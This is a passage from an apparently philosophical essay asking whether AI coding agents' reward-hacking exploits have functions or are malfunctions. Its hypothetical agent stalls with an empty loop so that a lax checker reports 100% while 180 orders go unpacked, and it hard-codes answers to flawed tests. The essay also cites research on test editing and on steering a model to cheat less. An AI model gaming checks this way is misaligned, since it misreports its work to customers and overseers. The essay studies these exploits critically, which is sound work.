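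If the company trained on all 1,000 sessions, stalling would stay at 9%. The next model would copy it, but not because of its score. If the company kept only sessions whose programs the customer went on using, stalling would probably die out, because the programs from sessions with stalling are useless in the warehouse.

The company's filter chooses among attempts before the imitation begins, so this case looks more like selection than learning to imitate text did earlier. The filter provides the competition that Garson's theory requires, and imitation is close to the copying that Millikan's requires. If the company instead gives the next model the same tasks and rewards that model's attempts with the same faulty checker, stalling can become a reinforced exploit in the usual way.

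Developers already filter a model's outputs by score and train on those that pass. The systems described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) do this mostly for reasoning problems rather than customers' jobs. Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels that its evaluator had marked correct and suggested that others could train models on them. Those models could learn any exploit that the evaluator missed.

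Records can also help remove an exploit. Chen and colleagues took recorded sessions from their training problems, replaced the last piece of feedback with the result of a false test, and still rewarded only programs that passed the correct hidden tests. The model made 855 hacking errors when trained without this data and 85 when trained with it. The model trained with the data did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to act on feedback.

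### What has the function, and when

These processes can give stalling a function in one thing but not in another. Anyone judging whether stalling has a function therefore has to specify which thing the function would belong to (its *bearer*) and at what time.

| Bearer | When stalling could have the function of scoring well |
|---|---|
| The released model's weights | Never from this later history, while the weights stay frozen |
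| A session | After the agent has repeated stalling a few times because of its score, until the session ends |
| A program in an evolutionary search | After the search has kept and copied its ancestors because their stalling scored well |
| The line of models | From the next version on, if the company trained it on sessions chosen for their score |

When the agent stalls at the twelfth warehouse, stalling has a function in that session because of what happened at the earlier warehouses. But those events didn't change the model's weights, so stalling has no function as a disposition of the weights. It also has none in a new session that another customer opens with the same model.

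A function can also belong to a system larger than the model. Suppose the surrounding program lets the agent save notes for later sessions, and after its first success the agent writes that unfinished runs do not lower the score. If later sessions keep using the note because it leads to high scores, stalling can spread across ten thousand warehouses while the weights stay frozen. Stalling would then have a function in the agent, which includes the notes, but not in the model alone.

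A function depends on what has already happened. If the company trains its next model on this year's stalls, next year's stalls may have a function, but this year's do not gain one retroactively. The first stall has no direct function in any of the bearers, though it could still have a derived function if a selected mechanism produced it.

Premise (2) should therefore be that, by the time in question, no process, whether training or any other, had retained earlier instances of the exploit because of their effect in the bearer concerned. Training records alone cannot establish this for a deployed agent. One would also need its session logs, its saved notes, and the rules that determined what any search or filter kept.

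## Whether an unselected exploit is a malfunction

Even if stalling is not a function of the released agent, the agent did not necessarily malfunction when it stalled. Thumping is not a function of the heart, but a heart doesn't malfunction by thumping. Anyone who calls stalling a malfunction has to say which function the agent failed to perform.

### A thump, a diseased heart and a glow-worm

On the selected-effects theory, an effect without a function may be just a by-product, like the thump of a heart. A by-product can still do harm. If the thump keeps a man awake at night, it harms him, but his heart is working properly.

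A diseased heart does have something wrong with it, because it can't pump even in conditions in which healthy hearts do.

A sound part can also fail because of its surroundings. Male European glow-worms find females by their glow, and even dim artificial light makes this harder. Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, describe a male in a brightly lit town who finds no mate, though his eyes may be perfect. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, quote a 2023 paper in which Millikan distinguishes malfunctioning from merely failing to perform a function. She points out that many normal traits succeed only some of the time because they need help from the environment or from the rest of the animal.

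This raises the problem of which surroundings count as normal. Millikan argues that normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which earlier mice survived by behaving as mice do, not those of the average mouse. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in space, but those would not be normal conditions for the mouse left behind. By the same reasoning, what is normal for the coding agent depends on the conditions in which training rewarded it, so flawed checkers would not be normal even if most of its customers had them.

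### What the stalling agent failed to do

Which of these cases stalling belongs to depends on what training selected. Suppose first that training selected a disposition to solve the task. Then the agent failed on the 180 orders it didn't pack, and its failure looks more like the glow-worm's than the diseased heart's. Stalling is advantageous in the warehouse because the checker there ignores unfinished runs, which no checker in training did.

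An experimenter could investigate why the agent failed to pack the orders by giving it the same orders and a checker that counts unfinished runs as wrong. If the agent then packed them properly, the flaw in the original checker would explain the failure. If it still couldn't pack them, they might be harder than anything it had learned to do, in which case the failure wouldn't be a malfunction.

Changed conditions do not explain every novel exploit. Suppose that one training checker ignored unfinished runs, but the agent never happened to stall under that checker. Stalling at the warehouse would still be novel, because training never rewarded it, even though the agent had encountered the same flaw in training. Someone who thinks that training selected for solving the task would then have to find a defect in the agent or accept that its disposition to solve the task was never completely reliable.

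A defect is hard to find in a frozen model. A diseased heart is defective by comparison with other hearts, but every copy of the agent has the same weights, so the copy in the warehouse is not a damaged version of anything. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero similarly argue that software, considered as a type, can *misfunction* in a limited sense but cannot *dysfunction*. An artefact dysfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it may do that but sometimes has unwanted effects as well.

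If training selected for passing the check, the agent didn't fail at all, because the stalling program passed.

If training selected only for hard-coding, stalling is a by-product. The agent didn't hard-code at the warehouse, but its disposition to hard-code didn't fail if the checker's code contained no correct packings to copy, because the disposition then had nothing to respond to. Fagerberg and Garson use Karen Neander's term *response function* for a function of doing something only when a certain signal is present. A toaster's function is to heat its coils when it is plugged in and someone presses the lever, so it fails if it heats up while unplugged, but not if it stays cold.

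### Finding the faulty part

Fagerberg and Garson would not accept the glow-worm as a case of failure without malfunction. In their view, a part's proper function is only its most immediate contribution. The heart's function is to pump, and circulating the blood is the function of the whole circulatory system, so a heart that keeps pumping when a blocked artery stops the blood has not failed at anything. Similarly, the glow-worm's eyes do their own job, and finding a mate is a more remote effect to which eyes normally contribute. Bad surroundings can stop a part from doing even its own job, as when an animal starves, but they count this as a dysfunction.

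One of their arguments is about repair. When a car's engine stops, a mechanic has to find the part that isn't doing its job. If every part's function were to make the car go, every part would be failing, and the mechanic would have no more reason to replace the faulty one than the crankshaft.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. If every part of the network had the function of solving the customer's problem, then even the part that read the checker's code would have failed, though it read the code accurately. On Fagerberg and Garson's view, that part worked, and so did whatever turned the plan into a valid program. Only the part that led the agent to choose stalling over packing may have malfunctioned. To know whether it did, we need to know what training selected it for. It failed if training selected it for choosing approaches that solve the task, but not if training selected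 it for choosing approaches that pass the checker.

Fagerberg and Garson's dispute with the philosopher Jerome Wakefield bears on hard-coding. A newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and follows that thing. Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a porcupine first. He thinks something in the gosling is dysfunctional, because the gosling would keep looking for a porcupine even if someone put it next to its mother. Fagerberg and Garson reply that the imprinting mechanism did exactly what it was supposed to do, and that the image may even have the derived function of making the gosling follow porcupines.

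Hard-coding resembles the gosling's attachment to the porcupine. The agent learned it from flawed tests and may keep doing it for a customer whose tests are much more thorough. Stalling would probably stop once the flaw that prompted it was fixed, because the agent worked out how to stall from the checker's code. So Wakefield's test counts more strongly against hard-coding, the exploit with the selection history, than against stalling.

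Fagerberg and Garson's reply presumably implies that the training procedure did not malfunction either, since it strengthened what the tests rewarded. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats the various forms of reward hacking in language models as the natural result of training capable models with imperfect scores, rather than as random errors.

### What people want the agent for

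A customer who receives a useless packing program may not care what training selected. The agent is an artefact, and people usually judge artefacts by what someone wants from them. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several accounts of what gives an artefact its function, including its designers' intentions and its users' practices and goals. *Do ecosystems have functions?* gives the example of a stapler, which is malfunctioning if it doesn't staple properly, even if it would still make a good paperweight. But if its owner decides to make it a paperweight, a new standard applies.

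*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies the designers' standard to chatbots. It borrows the phrase "proper function" from Millikan but bases the function on what the designers intended the model to do, which was to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. A thermostat has no intentions, but it does what its designers intended when it displays the right temperature. By the same reasoning, the coding agent is meant to write working programs. Its hard-coded postage function and its stalling packing program both fall short of that standard, however the agent came to write them.

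An exploit can still be a malfunction even though the company also designed the tests and the reward, and the agent does exactly what those encouraged. Their design only explains why the agent fails to do what the company intended. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) allows that an artefact can malfunction relative to its makers' intentions while operating as its actual structure dictates.

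*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes widening the standard to include what people do with a system after its release. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

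Some philosophers would find this too generous. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* compares Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner, and it became a toy after children began to play with it and its makers adapted it by adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have changed the basic formula to lubricate better, so on this view it is still only a water displacer. If the warehouse firm asked the coding agent for wedding speeches, writing them would become one of its functions at once under the deployment theory, but only after someone trained it on speeches under the Play-Doh theory. Under both theories, writing packing programs is one of its functions, because the company built the agent to write working code.

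Deployment functions also change with the user. If a security company used the agent to look for holes in checkers, stalling would perform the agent's deployment function and would no longer be an exploit. A prompt can also make the intended task unclear. When Gerson and Aditya told their models to get the highest score possible, it was debatable whether they were using the models to play a game well or to score points by any means.

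### Parts that nobody designed

An intention can give the whole agent a function, but engineers don't write the inner parts of a neural network by hand. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks therefore get no functions from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, he argued this because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those parts do.

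*Why functions are not special dispositions* describes an influential theory by Houkes and Vermaas, on which a designer can justifiably ascribe a function to an item only if the designer believes that the item has the relevant capacity and that the plan for using it works partly because of that capacity. An engineer who has never heard of a particular group of artificial neurons can't believe anything about its capacities.

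The 2026 proposal responds with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals help it do so by forming them. On the proposal's definition, a component has the function F if, by doing F, it contributes to the deployment function of the whole. A group of neurons can therefore have a function that no engineer has thought about.

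This definition has an odd consequence for the coding agent. Suppose one part of the network only drives hard-coding. It never contributes to a working program, so it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction, even though the agent fails its own deployment function whenever that part takes over. But if a part that normally helps the agent choose sound approaches leads it to stall at the warehouse, that part has malfunctioned, because it failed to make its usual contribution. The difference depends on what each part contributes to working code, not on what training rewarded. If the part behind hard-coding also helped produce working programs, it could malfunction too.

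According to the proposal, functions based on training are irrelevant to what interpretability researchers want. These researchers study the insides of models to predict and repair failures and to make models more useful. They want to know how a part contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from what training stabilised. This seems right for much of their work, but training history is directly relevant when researchers ask why a model has a bad habit. For example, OpenAI could tie its model's test editing to a lax grader only by comparing two training runs.

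### A role without a standard

Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines function without appeal to history or intentions. On his definition, as quoted in *dispositionalism and dysfunction*, an item's function is relative to a capacity of a larger system and to an analysis that explains that capacity. The item must be able to perform the function, and its doing so must be part of what explains the system's capacity.

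Hard-coding and stalling both have functions relative to the agent's capacity to get high scores, because both help to explain the scores, but neither has a function relative to the agent's capacity to write working programs. Stalling plays its causal role from the first time it works, so being new doesn't affect whether it has a function.

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's parts in much the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing a component's functional role by what activates it, what happens after it is active, or preferably both, none of which requires training records.

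Cummins's account does not allow for malfunction. His definition requires an item to be able to perform its function, so a broken can opener does not have the function of opening cans and cannot fail at it. Millikan objects to the account because clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle although they have no purpose.

A selected-effects theorist can still use Cummins's notion of function alongside her own. Millikan (2021) treats *exaptations* (roughly, traits that selection did not shape for their present use) and biologically useful *spandrels* (by-products) as kinds of Cummins function. If no selected mechanism produced stalling, it would belong with these, because it would function *as* a way to get a high score without having that as its purpose.

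The first three rows of the table below apply the selected-effects theory under different assumptions about what training selected besides the habit of hard-coding. They use Garson's and Shea's versions of the theory, in which hard-coding has a function because it was itself rewarded.

| Theory | Hard-coding (reinforced) | Stalling (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, if training selected nothing else relevant | Performs its function | By-product with no function |
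| Selected effects, if training also selected for passing the check | Performs its function | Performs an inherited function |
| Selected effects, if training also selected for solving the task | Performs its own function, while the agent fails to solve the task | The agent fails to solve the task, probably because conditions changed |
| Designers' intentions | The agent fails | The agent fails |
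| Deployment functions | The agent fails | The agent fails |
| Causal role | Helps to get the score, with no standard to fail | Helps to get the score, with no standard to fail |

Only the selected-effects theory treats the two exploits differently. On either intention-based theory, the agent was supposed to write a working program and didn't, so both exploits are malfunctions, even though hard-coding once earned reward.

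### Blame

If the warehouse firm complains, the company can't defend itself by replying that stalling was never a function of its agent. That may be true, but the company sold the agent to write working programs. Similarly, a carmaker can't excuse a car that catches fire by pointing out that nobody selected the design for burning.

Training history helps to trace responsibility. If the agent hard-codes, the company's own tests rewarded it for that, and the company could have found this out from its records. If the agent stalls, it is exploiting a flaw in the firm's checker, but the company may still share the blame if it knew that its agent tended to exploit new checkers and sold it without a warning. Its share of the blame depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented, and training records are only part of the evidence for that.

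de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, examine an argument that would give developers more of the blame. According to that argument, software never malfunctions, so every failure that isn't due to the hardware is a design error, and software engineers have wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts. De Haas and Houkes find that it rests on questionable assumptions, one of which they call "complete control". That assumption looks especially weak for a trained network, whose weights nobody chose one by one. But a company can be responsible for a product it doesn't fully control, particularly if it knew as much when it released it.

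### Repair

An exploit's selection history also suggests where to start a repair. The company can address hard-coding by fixing the postage tests and retraining the agent, but stalling has no rewarded episode to correct. Fixing the checker would close only one gap, so the company would also have to look for whatever makes the agent use such gaps.

Engineers can sometimes act on a mechanism without knowing its history. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories, none involving hacking, to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In three open models, this "task badness" rose as failures accumulated. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a hack. Qwen3.6-27B cheated less when the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of the pattern from its activity, which they could do without knowing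 whether training had ever rewarded those hacks.

The experiment also shows why anyone repairing a model should find out what else a mechanism does. When the researchers subtracted more of the pattern, the model began to interpret failing tests as passing. The same activity apparently helped it notice its own failures, which any coding agent needs to do. The pattern also worked less well as a warning of hacking in GPT-OSS-20B, where it distinguished hacking runs from honest solutions but not from honest failures.

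### Evaluation

An evaluator can use a model's training history to choose tests. A company that knows its agent learned to hard-code should check the agent's programs on inputs the agent hasn't seen. Novel exploits are harder to plan for, and testing for them requires checkers with flaws the agent hasn't encountered. But training history is no reason to mark a failed program more or less harshly, since the packing program leaves 180 orders unpacked whether the agent learned the exploit in training or found it later.

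Failure at a function also doesn't capture everything that matters about an exploit. Suppose the agent had honestly tried to pack all 500 orders, but its program had been too slow for the same 180. The firm's checker would still have printed 100%, and the agent would have failed the same standard. Yet the firm would have more reason to distrust an agent that put in an empty loop so that the failures wouldn't count. Explaining that difference requires looking at how the agent chose its program and what it told the firm, not just at whether it performed its function.

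A behaviour can also lack a function and be welcome. Suppose the agent reads the checker and, instead of stalling, tells the firm that unfinished runs don't count towards the percentage. If training never rewarded a warning like this, and no selected mechanism produced it, then the warning has no function either on the selected-effects theory, though the firm would be glad of it.
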